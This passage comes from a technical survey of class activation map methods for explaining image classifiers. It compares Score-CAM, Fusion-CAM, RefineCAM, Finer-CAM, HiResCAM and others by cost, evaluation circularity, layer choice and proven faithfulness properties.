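The maps are also worse than Grad-CAM's at pointing to the object. On ResNet-50, their hottest point fell inside the box marked around the object 59.4% of the time, compared with 69.8% for Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues argue that localization is a poor test of an explanation because a classifier also uses an object's surroundings. The class probability fell by 67% on average when VGG-16 was given only the contents of the box, and by 44% when it was given only what lay outside. This suggests that context matters a great deal, although a photograph with a rectangle cut out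 is unlike anything in the training data.

### Eigen-CAM: a map without a class

Eshghi and colleagues list Eigen-CAM among the gradient-free methods. It sets the channel weights by principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few combinations of them, and doesn't test the classifier's output.

The calculation starts from a table with one row for each cell and one column for each feature map. The first principal component is the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that gives the weighted sum of the columns the largest total squared value. This weighted sum is the heat map. (Many uses of principal components subtract each column's mean first, which changes the result.) In the whisker and collar example, the two maps do not overlap, and their squared totals are 16 for the whisker map and 4 for the collar map. The weights are therefore 1 for the whisker map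 and 0 for the collar map, and only the top left cell is bright.

Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class in its calculation, so an image gets the same map for "cat", "dog" and "fire engine". The map therefore cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another, or which parts of the picture counted against a class. Eigen-CAM also doesn't use the network's head, so replacing the head's weights with random numbers would make the network's answers meaningless but leave the heat map unchanged. The map shows the strongest pattern in the target layer, which may well be the main object, so it can look like a good explanation.

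### What the extra runs cost

Score-CAM needs about one forward pass for each feature map, or about 512 for VGG-16's last convolutional layer and 2,048 for ResNet-50's, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one.

Ablation-CAM needs the same number of runs, but in principle each run has to cover only the head, because the photograph stays the same. Not all software takes advantage of this. For example, a copy of the pytorch-grad-cam library on Hugging Face stores the target layer's output but not the output of the layers before it. Recipro-CAM needs only 49 runs of the head for a 7 × 7 grid.

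Byun and Lee timed several methods on 1,000 photographs with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, published times for methods including Group-CAM, described below. Opti-CAM's times come from Torres Figueroa (2024), in *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models*, and are for ViT-B, a vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolution). Times are in seconds per image and are comparable only within a column.

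| Method | Byun and Lee | Dekdegue and colleagues | Torres Figueroa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.14 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.014 | – | – |
| Group-CAM | – | 0.50 | – |
| Score-CAM | 2.04 | 4.04 | 23.7 |
| Opti-CAM | – | – | 16.1 |
| Fusion-CAM | – | 4.22 | – |

At the speeds Byun and Lee measured, mapping the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take about 13 minutes with Grad-CAM and 28 hours with Score-CAM. Score-CAM's two seconds per image is a tolerable wait for a doctor examining one scan, but the difference matters for anyone checking a whole dataset.

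*Group-CAM* (2021) and *Cluster-CAM* (2023) save time by treating similar feature maps as a group. Group-CAM combines each group into a single mask, so it needs one run per group. In the tests by Dekdegue and colleagues, it was about eight times faster than Score-CAM and had similar results on most of their ImageNet measures. gScoreCAM uses gradients to select the most promising feature maps and makes masks only from those.

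### When the method resembles the test

Researchers often test heat maps by masking the photograph and measuring the change in the output. Average Drop, a common measure, is the average percentage fall in class probability when the input contains only what the heat map highlights. Score-CAM sets its weights by a very similar procedure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Opti-CAM goes further and searches for the mask that produces the highest class score.

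The argument for this approach is that it measures effects directly, because running the network on a masked image shows what it does when part of the picture is missing. If a faithful map is one that identifies the regions with the largest effects, it makes sense to build the map from measured effects.

The objection to these methods is that they have an advantage in any test that uses the same kind of masking. The concern also applies to an older method outside this family, which searches for a small region whose removal lowers the output most. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) describes that method as "directly optimizing the deletion metric".

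Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 fit the objection. The insertion and deletion tests gradually add or remove pixels in the order given by the heat map. Fake-CAM is a deliberately useless map that highlights almost the entire picture.

| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
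| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 62.0 | 19.7 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 50.7 | 28.1 |

Average Drop ranks the methods in exactly the reverse order of the other two tests. Zhang and colleagues respond that insertion and deletion favour small, compact maps. They also propose another measure, Average Gain, which rewards masks that raise the class probability. Fake-CAM, the useless map, scores only 1.6 on it, compared with 17.6 for Grad-CAM and 68.8 for Opti-CAM. The circularity remains, however, because Average Gain still rewards a high output on the masked photograph.

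Other results are more mixed. On VGG-16, Opti-CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion but worse on insertion. Wang and colleagues found that Score-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on both tests for VGG-16, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it did worse on both.

A lead on Average Drop is weak evidence that these methods are more faithful than Grad-CAM, because any side effects of masking influence both the method and the test. For example, if a blank background happened to push the network towards "cat", Opti-CAM would tend to produce masks that blanked the background, and its Average Drop score would improve as a result. A good score is not suspicious in itself, since a method that measures effects on the network's output should do well on a test of those effects.

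### Combining the two families

Several methods combine gradients with masking or removal. FD-CAM (2022) merges gradient-based channel weights with weights obtained by switching groups of feature maps on and off. Fusion-CAM (2026) combines finished heat maps, usually one from Grad-CAM and one from Score-CAM.

It first sets the lowest 10% of values in the Grad-CAM map to zero, to remove noise. It then masks the photograph with each of the two maps, measures the class output and uses the results to weight the maps in a sum. The last step compares this sum with the Score-CAM map, after weighting both by their own masked outputs. If the two values at a pixel are *L₁* and *L₂*, their similarity is S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|, and the final value is:

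S × max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) × (L₁ + L₂)/2

Values of 0.8 and 0.6 have a similarity of 0.8 and produce 0.78, close to the larger value. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 have a similarity of 0.2 and produce 0.58, closer to their average. Dekdegue and colleagues interpret similar values as a sign of reliable evidence. However, some of the agreement arises because the sum already contains the Score-CAM map.

On ImageNet photographs, Fusion-CAM had an Average Drop of 13.3%, compared with 20.1% for Score-CAM and 26.3% for Grad-CAM. It also had the best insertion score, but its deletion score was worse than Grad-CAM's. Fusion-CAM's evaluation is more circular than Score-CAM's, because Fusion-CAM uses masked outputs to weight whole heat maps as well as feature maps. Dekdegue and colleagues also recommend the 10% threshold based on Average Drop and a related measure, and their main comparison uses the scores for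 that threshold.

Another result in the same comparison suggests caution about small differences. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should produce identical maps at ResNet-50's last layer, and Zhang and colleagues report identical scores for them. Dekdegue and colleagues, also using ResNet-50, report Average Drops of 26.3% for Grad-CAM and 22.5% for XGrad-CAM. Something other than the two formulas must account for this 3.8-point gap, perhaps the choice of layer or a software detail. The gap is larger than the 2.4 points separating XGrad-CAM from Score-CAM.

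## The choice of layer, score and comparison class

Two papers' results for "Grad-CAM" can come from different computations, because the name doesn't specify which layer supplies the feature maps, whether the gradient is of the class score or the class probability, or how the software enlarges and rescales the result. Papers often omit some of these settings.

Even "the last convolutional layer" is ambiguous. In ResNet-50, a normalization step and a ReLU come between the last convolution and the pooling, so software can read the feature maps before or after them. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, tried both on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. After the ReLU, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM are identical and have an Average Drop of 13.8%. Directly after the convolution, Grad-CAM has an Average Drop of 16.9% and XGrad-CAM 40.0%. XGrad-CAM divides by the sum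 of each feature map's values, and before the ReLU the positive and negative values can nearly cancel, which probably explains its higher Average Drop. On VGG-16, the same kind of change raised Grad-CAM++'s Average Drop from 22.4% to 67.3%, not far below the 75.0% for random channel weights.

Software can also change the formula itself. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, found programs called "Grad-CAM" that set negative gradients to zero before averaging. They also found that the extra factor in Grad-CAM++, *aₖ(i)*, was nearly always close to ½ on VGG-16. A constant factor has no effect on the finished map, so comparing Grad-CAM++ with one of these programs means comparing two nearly identical methods. The correction for small objects in Grad-CAM++ also mostly disappeared.

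### Deep and shallow layers

A map from ResNet-50's last stage has 7 × 7 cells, while one from its second stage has 56 × 56. The second-stage grid is finer, but feature maps there respond to edges and textures, which occur all over a photograph. A feature map that detects vertical edges is active on both a cat's legs and the legs of a nearby table, and the channel's single weight brightens or darkens both.

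*Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) computed maps from individual layers with weights similar to Score-CAM's. The maps from early layers highlighted details across the whole picture and depended much less on the class than those from later layers. LayerCAM's cell-by-cell weights can separate the cat's legs from the table's, but they rely on gradients that have passed back through many layers and tend to be noisy.

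Several methods therefore combine layers. For LayerCAM, Jiang and colleagues boost the faint maps from shallow layers and then take the largest value at each position across the maps. A pixel is bright in the combined map if it is bright in any of the originals, so noise from a shallow layer can remain.

Poly-CAM starts with the map from the last layer and refines it one stage at a time. At each step, it enlarges the current map and multiplies it by the next shallower one, after dividing each value in the shallower map by the average of its block. Suppose a coarse cell has a value of 0.8, and the four finer cells it covers have values of 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, so the refined values are 2.4, 0.8, 0 and 0, which still average 0.8. The deep layer determines how much importance the block receives, and the shallow layer determines where in the block it goes. (Interpolation between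 blocks makes this only approximately true in practice.)

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the best version of Poly-CAM had an insertion score of 0.67 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.65 for both LayerCAM and Grad-CAM. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.28, compared with 0.30 and 0.31. These gains are small and take a lot of computation. Poly-CAM tests every feature map in five layers, which for ResNet-50 means about 3,900 masked copies of each photograph, and the best version runs the network a second time for each copy, with the mask reversed.

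### RefineCAM

RefineCAM, from Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, is simpler. It computes a map at a shallow layer and at each of several deeper layers, stretches them all to the size of the photograph and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

refined map = map₁ × map₂ × … × mapₙ

RefineCAM multiplies the maps from different layers, so a table leg with 0.9 in the shallow map and 0.1 in the deep one ends up at 0.09, while a whisker with 0.6 and 0.8 ends up at 0.48. A pixel has to be bright in every map to stay bright, so the method can remove noise but cannot restore anything missing from one of the maps.

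Domeniconi and colleagues scored the maps with ARCC, which combines an ablation test with rewards for compact and stable maps. The table shows the average score on 1,000 ImageNet photographs before and after refinement. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a recent convolutional network and Swin-Tiny is a vision transformer.

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
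| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

Refinement helped the first three methods on every convolutional network, but it made Guided Grad-CAM worse on every network and hurt most methods on Swin-Tiny. The "before" scores are for maps from the shallowest layer, which few people use. The table therefore shows that RefineCAM improves shallow maps, but not that its maps are better than an ordinary map from the last layer.

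Some of the gain may also come from compactness alone, because multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to leave fewer bright pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, which is a root of the same product, and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.57 with it and 0.63 with the product. Taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, and the ablation part of ARCC depends only on that order, so the product's advantage must come from the parts that reward compactness and stability.

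### Enlarging and rescaling the map

Most software enlarges a heat map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. On a 7 × 7 grid, the centres of neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart. If one cell is 1 and the next is 0, the values fall linearly between their centres, reaching 0.5 halfway. A single bright cell therefore becomes a soft blob 64 pixels wide, whatever the shape of the object underneath.

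The outermost centres lie 16 pixels inside the picture's border, so the margins need a separate rule. Some software fills the margins by repeating the outer values. Another common setting moves the outermost centres to the corners of the picture, which shifts parts of the map by up to 16 pixels.

Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025), in *JAFAR*, show how much the method of enlargement can matter. They applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer and changed only how they increased the resolution of its features. The Average Drop was 19.0% with bilinear interpolation, 17.4% with their method and from 8.5% to 66.9% with others. Their method uses the photograph as a guide, so its maps closely follow the outlines of objects. Because these outlines come partly from the photograph, they are weak evidence that the classifier used the object's exact shape.

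Dividing each map by its own largest value hides how strong the evidence is, as the CAM example showed. Many programs first subtract the lowest value, which hides even more. Cells with values of 10, 11 and 12 then become 0, 0.5 and 1, as do cells with values of 0, 1 and 2. Dividing the maps for different classes by the same number would preserve the comparison between them. If the map for "cat" peaked at 8 and the map for "fox" at 0.8, dividing both by 8 would give peaks of 1 and 0.1.

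### Class score or class probability

Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM with the class score, but Lerma and Lucas found programs that use the class probability instead. One reason is that a third-party model may give access only to its probabilities.

The choice changes what the map explains. A cat's class score rises with anything that counts as evidence for a cat, but its probability rises only if the evidence favours the cat over other classes. Cai proved how the two kinds of Grad-CAM map are related. If *M* is a class's map from its score, before the final ReLU, and *p* is the class's probability, then:

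probability map for cat = p(cat) × [ p(fox) × (M(cat) − M(fox)) + p(sofa) × (M(cat) − M(sofa)) + … ]

The sum adds the differences between the cat's map and each other class's map, giving more weight to the more likely classes.

In the earlier example with three classes, the cat had a probability of 87%, the fox 12% and the sofa 2%. Suppose pointed ears contribute 4 to the scores of both the cat and the fox, and whiskers contribute 1 to the cat's score only. In the score map, the ears are four times as bright as the whiskers. In the probability map, the ears' equal contributions to the cat and the fox cancel out, leaving only a small effect from favouring the cat over the sofa. The ears get a value of about 0.06 and the whiskers about 0.12, so the whiskers are twice as bright.

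Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give an argument for using probabilities. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 15, 13 and 11 give the same probabilities as 5, 3 and 1. But if that amount depends on the image, it changes the gradient of every class score. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities while the maps computed from their scores differ.

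*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses an altered network to show that a heat map based on class scores can highlight something with no influence on the probabilities. The alteration adds the same quantity to every class score, and this quantity depends strongly on the top left cell of the final pooling layer. The probabilities and the heat maps based on them stay the same, but the heat maps based on class scores become badly distorted. The paper doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a network.

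The main drawback of probabilities is that their gradients vanish when the network is very confident. If the cat's probability is almost 1, all the others are almost 0, and so is every term in the formula. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The score map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not. Rescaling should in principle make even a very faint map visible, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds this probability to 1, which probably erased the pattern before the map was rescaled.

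For this reason, Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with class scores. To avoid blank maps, Cai adds the class score to the logarithm of the probability. The resulting map includes comparisons with other classes when the prediction is uncertain, but is almost the same as the score map when the prediction is confident. Two maps from the same method can therefore explain different things.

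### Explaining the difference between two classes

A probability map mixes comparisons with every other class. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, let the user choose the comparison. Their method replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with a difference:

score of the chosen class − γ × score of a similar class

The number γ sets the strength of the comparison, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM. Because differentiation is linear, each channel weight becomes the chosen class's weight minus γ times the similar class's weight. The method doesn't need a picture of the similar class.

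One of their examples is the blue grosbeak, which resembles the grandala. Both birds have blue bodies, but their wings differ in colour. Suppose one feature map has a value of 5 on the blue body, and another has a value of 3 on the wing. The body map has a weight of 2 for both species. The wing map has a weight of 1 for the grosbeak and −1 for the grandala.

| Map for "blue grosbeak" | Body | Wing |
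|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (γ = 0) | 10 | 3 |
| Finer-CAM, default strength (γ = 0.6) | 4 | 4.8 |
| Finer-CAM, full strength (γ = 1) | 0 | 6 |

The body disappears at full strength because it raises both scores equally. The network may still have used the body to rule out hundreds of other species.

Subtracting one finished heat map from the other gives a different answer. The grandala's map has 10 on the body and −3 on the wing, and ReLU turns the −3 into zero. This removes the evidence against the grandala, so the difference on the wing is 3 instead of 6. Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy results.

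The result also depends on the comparison class. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, a small bird, Finer-CAM highlighted the wing when comparing it with the Patagonian sierra finch, the head with the canary and the back with the bananaquit. By default, the method averages the comparisons with the three most similar classes.

The researchers tested Finer-CAM by masking the 5% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring how much further the probability of the right class fell than that of the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The ordinary deletion score fell only from 0.079 to 0.076. On another bird dataset, the share of the heat inside the box around the bird rose from 58.2% to 62.9%.

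The relative drop favours Finer-CAM by design, because the method looks for regions that separate the right class from similar ones. Zhang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing only with the class the network ranks second directly optimizes this measure, and this comparison gave the highest value, 0.198. The better localization is more independent evidence, but it shows only that the maps contain less background, which does not establish that they are more faithful. Finer-CAM also helped little when the classifier was wrong or when no other class resembled the right one.

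### Vision transformers

These experiments used vision transformers, to which researchers often apply the same formulas. A typical vision transformer cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Arranging the tokens in a 14 × 14 grid turns each position in the list into something like a feature map, but several assumptions from convolutional networks no longer hold. Eshghi and colleagues point out that convolution has locality built in, whereas attention carries information over long distances. A token can contain information from any other patch from the first layer onwards, so a bright cell may reflect something on the far side of the picture. Token values can also be negative, and a negative value times a negative weight looks like evidence for the class. Many of these networks compute the class scores from a separate class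 token, so the patch tokens in the final layer have no effect on the scores and their gradients are zero. Swin transformers average their patch tokens instead, which makes the last layer usable. At that layer of the smallest Swin model, Grad-CAM had an Average Drop of 31.9%, compared with 73.2% for random weights. But when Cai moved the target layer to an earlier point within the last block, most methods, including Grad-CAM, did no better than random weights on the study's main measures.

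## What has been proved about the maps

Most proofs about class activation maps concern the classifier's head, which is often simple enough to analyse exactly. These proofs establish a fault in Grad-CAM and the conditions under which HiResCAM avoids it.

### Credit for a cell that the head does not use

Suppose the target layer has a single 2 × 2 feature map, with a 4 at the top left, a 4 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. The head flattens the map and gives the top left cell a weight of 1 and the other three a weight of 0. The class score is 4, and all of it comes from the top left cell. Changing the value in the bottom right cell would not change the score.

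Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number, whereas HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own weight.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Head's weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After rescaling, the Grad-CAM map shows both corners at full brightness, so a reader would conclude that they mattered equally.

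Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) describe the fault in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* as a violation of the dummy axiom, a rule from game theory that a feature with no effect on the output should get no credit. They show that Grad-CAM breaks this rule in the typical case, where the gradient differs between locations. The fault cannot occur at the last convolutional layer of a network with a pooled head, because the gradient there is the same throughout each feature map.

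### HiResCAM's guarantee

Draelos and Carin proved that a HiResCAM map shows exactly how much each cell contributes to the class score, under two conditions. The target layer must be the last convolutional layer, and the head must consist of one fully connected layer. The class score is then

class score = Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ(i) Aₖ(i) + b

where *wₖ(i)* is the class's weight for cell *i* of feature map *k*, and *b* is a constant. Only one term contains *Aₖ(i)*, so the gradient of the score with respect to that value is *wₖ(i)*. Before ReLU, the HiResCAM map is therefore

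heat map(i) = Σₖ wₖ(i) Aₖ(i)

which is the part of the score that comes from cell *i*. The cells of the map add up to the class score minus *b*. Setting every feature map to zero at cell *i* would lower the score by exactly the map's value there, and a cell whose weights are all zero always gets zero.

The proof fails for a head with several layers. In the earlier example, the score is ReLU(whiskers + ears − 3). If whiskers and ears are both 2, both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each feature a value of 2. But the score is only 1, and removing either feature lowers it by 1. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a similar guarantee for every architecture. For sensitive applications, they recommend CAM on a network with a pooled head or HiResCAM on one with a single fully connected layer.

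They also measured how far Grad-CAM maps are from the exact contributions, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that meet the conditions. On the ResNet, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. For HiResCAM it was necessarily zero for every class, because the exact contributions were defined by HiResCAM's own formula.

The guarantee covers the map before ReLU and rescaling, and these last steps matter even for CAM. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) shows that a finished CAM map fails three common requirements:

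- **Sensitivity:** if changing a location changes the output, that location should have a non-zero value. ReLU sets all negative cells to zero, including those that lowered the score.
- **Completeness:** the values should add up to the output, which the paper takes to be the class probability. They generally do not.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function should get the same map.

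The earlier CAM map, with values of 8, −2, 0 and 0, illustrates the last failure. Suppose another network adds 2 to every cell of every class's map. Softmax still gives the same probabilities, but after ReLU and division by the largest value, the original map becomes 1, 0, 0 and 0, while the new one becomes 1, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Subtracting the lowest value first makes the two maps identical, but it always sets the lowest cell to zero, so sensitivity still fails.

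Draelos and Carin argue that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful, because nobody can mark by hand the locations that a network used. An experiment can still refute a claim of faithfulness if researchers build a network that receives no information from part of the image.

### A network with a blind zone

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a theorem about such networks and ran an experiment on them. The theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, ReLU, max pooling and a single fully connected layer as its head. They set the head's weights to zero for the lower half of the pooled feature maps, so the lower half of the image cannot affect the score, apart from some overlap at the boundary. The other weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², as they might be before training.

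If the network has *V* filters and *V* is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at any cell is at least

(V − 20)/√V × √( h′w′ / 16π ) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖

Here *hw* is the number of cells in a feature map, *h′w′* is the number after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values under the filter. The expected value is therefore positive wherever the image is not completely black, even in the half that the network cannot use.

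The proof relies on the final ReLU. Each channel weight is an average of random head weights, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. For fixed filters, the weighted sum at any cell follows a normal distribution centred on zero. ReLU sets the negative values to zero and keeps the positive ones, which makes the average positive. The rest of the proof finds a lower bound for this average. The condition of more than 20 filters comes from that bound, but the average is positive with fewer too.

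This result is fairly weak for any particular network, because the expected value is an average over random networks. In any one of them, a given cell in the blind half has at best an even chance of being bright. The theorem also covers only untrained networks with a single convolutional layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying untrained networks by citing research which found that, in certain regimes, weights stay close to their starting values during training. They add that heads with one fully connected layer have been the dominant design since ResNet. However, ResNet also pools its feature maps, which gives every cell the same weight, so its head could not ignore half of the grid.

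For their experiment, Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, leaving a 14 × 14 grid of cells, and fixed at zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of cells to the head. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, then had no influence on the class scores. After training on ImageNet, the network had a top-5 accuracy of 87.0% and a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 90.4% and 71.5% for the same design without the weights fixed at zero.

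They made two test sets, STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN, each with 100 images, one per animal class. Each image shows two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the blind zone. Each STACK-MIX image joins the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. The image generator DALL·E 3 produced the STACK-GEN images from prompts for one animal "stacked on top of" another.

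The table shows how much of each map lay in the blind zone. The measure is the square root of the sum of squared values there, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. A uniformly bright map would score about 49, because the blind zone covers 24% of the map's area and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
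| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted parts of the image that the network could not have used. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure effects on the output, but they give each feature map a single weight. A feature map that responds to ears can get a high weight because of the upper animal and then highlight the lower animal's ears as well.

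The small gaps between the first four methods do not reliably rank them, because the standard deviation across images was 9 to 13 points on STACK-MIX. The images put the same kind of animal in both zones, which makes the fault easy to trigger. The experiment therefore shows that the fault persists after training, but not how often it misleads people looking at ordinary photographs.

HiResCAM's theorem doesn't cover this network, which has three fully connected layers. HiResCAM scored zero because a cell with only zero weights always has a zero gradient. But it left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% was invisible to the network.

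Receptive fields explain the difference. The fifth row of cells is the lowest still connected to the head, and it lines up with pixel rows 65 to 80. By the formula given earlier, each cell at this layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, so the receptive fields of the fifth row extend down to pixel row 170. A paw at row 150 can therefore raise the class score through a cell that the map displays around row 72. Interpolation spreads the heat no lower than row 88. The 82 rows from there to row 170, or 37% of the image, can affect the score but are always blank on the map.

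### The derivation of Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ multiplies each positive gradient by a factor *aₖ(i)*, which it derives mathematically. Lerma and Lucas found several errors in the derivation.

The derivation starts by requiring the class score to equal the sum of the feature maps' totals, each multiplied by its channel weight, and then tries to solve for the factors. Each class gives one equation, with an unknown factor for every cell of every feature map, or about 100,000 unknowns at VGG-16's last convolutional layer, so there are infinitely many solutions.

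To get a single answer, the derivation differentiates both sides while treating the factors as constants, even though they depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the answer is α = x. The differentiation also leaves out some terms, and the resulting factors may not satisfy the original equation. The practical formula assumes that the class output is the exponential of the class score, but the exponential of twice the score would be equally legitimate and give different factors.

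A method can work well despite a faulty derivation, so Lerma and Lucas also examined the factors that the formula produces and found that they were nearly always close to ½ on VGG-16. Each factor is 1/(2 + p), where p is the cell's gradient times the feature map's total. For a sample image, most values of p were between −0.2 and 0.15, which gave factors between about 0.48 and 0.53. The same pattern held across 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers.

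A few factors were enormous, ranging from about −1.4 million to 560,000, because the product was close to −2. Lerma and Lucas criticise the formula as numerically unstable. But this instability should rarely affect the heat map. If the feature maps contain no negative values, the product is negative only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ sets those gradients to zero.

Lerma and Lucas tested how close Grad-CAM++ is in practice to Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero. They took 4,219 images for which the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5, multiplied each image by each method's heat map, reran the network and compared the resulting class probabilities. The table gives the geometric mean of the ratios between the methods' probabilities, so 1 means equal performance.

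| Comparison | Maps from class scores | Maps from class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ vs Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive-gradient Grad-CAM vs Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ vs positive-gradient Grad-CAM | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of Grad-CAM++'s advantage on this test therefore comes from discarding negative gradients. The match is closer for class probabilities than for class scores. With scores, the logarithm of the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.41, a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the two methods could still perform quite differently on a single image.

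### Requirements that can conflict

XGrad-CAM is designed to meet two requirements described earlier, conservation of the class score and sensitivity. Sensitivity here has a stricter sense than above and concerns the effect of removing each feature map. Meeting both requirements does not prevent the averaging fault, because they constrain only totals. In the example at the start of this section, XGrad-CAM's channel weight is 0.5, so its map has a 2 in each corner. These add up to 4, which equals both the class score and the drop from removing the feature map. However, half the credit goes to a cell that the head does not use.

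The requirements can also contradict each other. In the earlier example of redundant whiskers and ears, removing either feature leaves the score at 1. If each has its own feature map, sensitivity requires both totals to be 0 but conservation requires them to add up to 1, so no choice of channel weights can satisfy both requirements.

Fu and colleagues therefore aimed to satisfy the requirements as closely as possible. They also tested a version of Ablation-CAM with rescaled weights that satisfies sensitivity exactly. On VGG-16, this version had a conservation error of 14.5%, compared with 5.1% for XGrad-CAM.

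### Shapley values

Shapley values, from game theory, are one way to resolve this conflict. They divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Each player's value is the average amount it adds to the payoff when players join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

If either whiskers or ears alone are enough, whichever joins first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each therefore gets a Shapley value of ½, and the values add up to the score, as conservation requires. If the network needs both features, whichever joins last adds 1, so each again gets ½. Shapley values therefore cannot distinguish a network that needs both features from one for which either is enough.

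Shapley values are the only way of dividing a game's payoff among its players that satisfies four axioms. Players with the same effect get the same credit, players with no effect get none, the credits add up to the total payoff, and when games are added together, each player's credit is the sum of its credits in the separate games. To apply Shapley values to an image classifier, researchers have to decide what the players are and what happens when a player is absent.

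**LIFT-CAM** treats whole feature maps as the players. In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) use the class score as the payoff and set absent feature maps to zero. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps, which gives 2⁵¹² combinations, too many to test. So LIFT-CAM approximates the Shapley values with DeepLIFT, which compares each value in the network with a reference value, here zero, and traces the effect of the differences in one backward pass.

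LIFT-CAM's approximation of Shapley values is exact when the head is linear. In other networks it depends on DeepLIFT, which breaks at least one of the two axioms that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) presents as fundamental. Jung and Oh compared the channel weights of several methods on VGG-16 with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 random channel orders. On ImageNet, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional, was 0.980 for LIFT-CAM, 0.972 for Ablation-CAM, 0.489 for Grad-CAM and 0.406 for XGrad-CAM.

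However, this comparison is unfair to Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, because their weights measure a feature map's contribution per unit of its value, while a Shapley value measures the map's total contribution. The two would differ even for a linear head, where both are exact.

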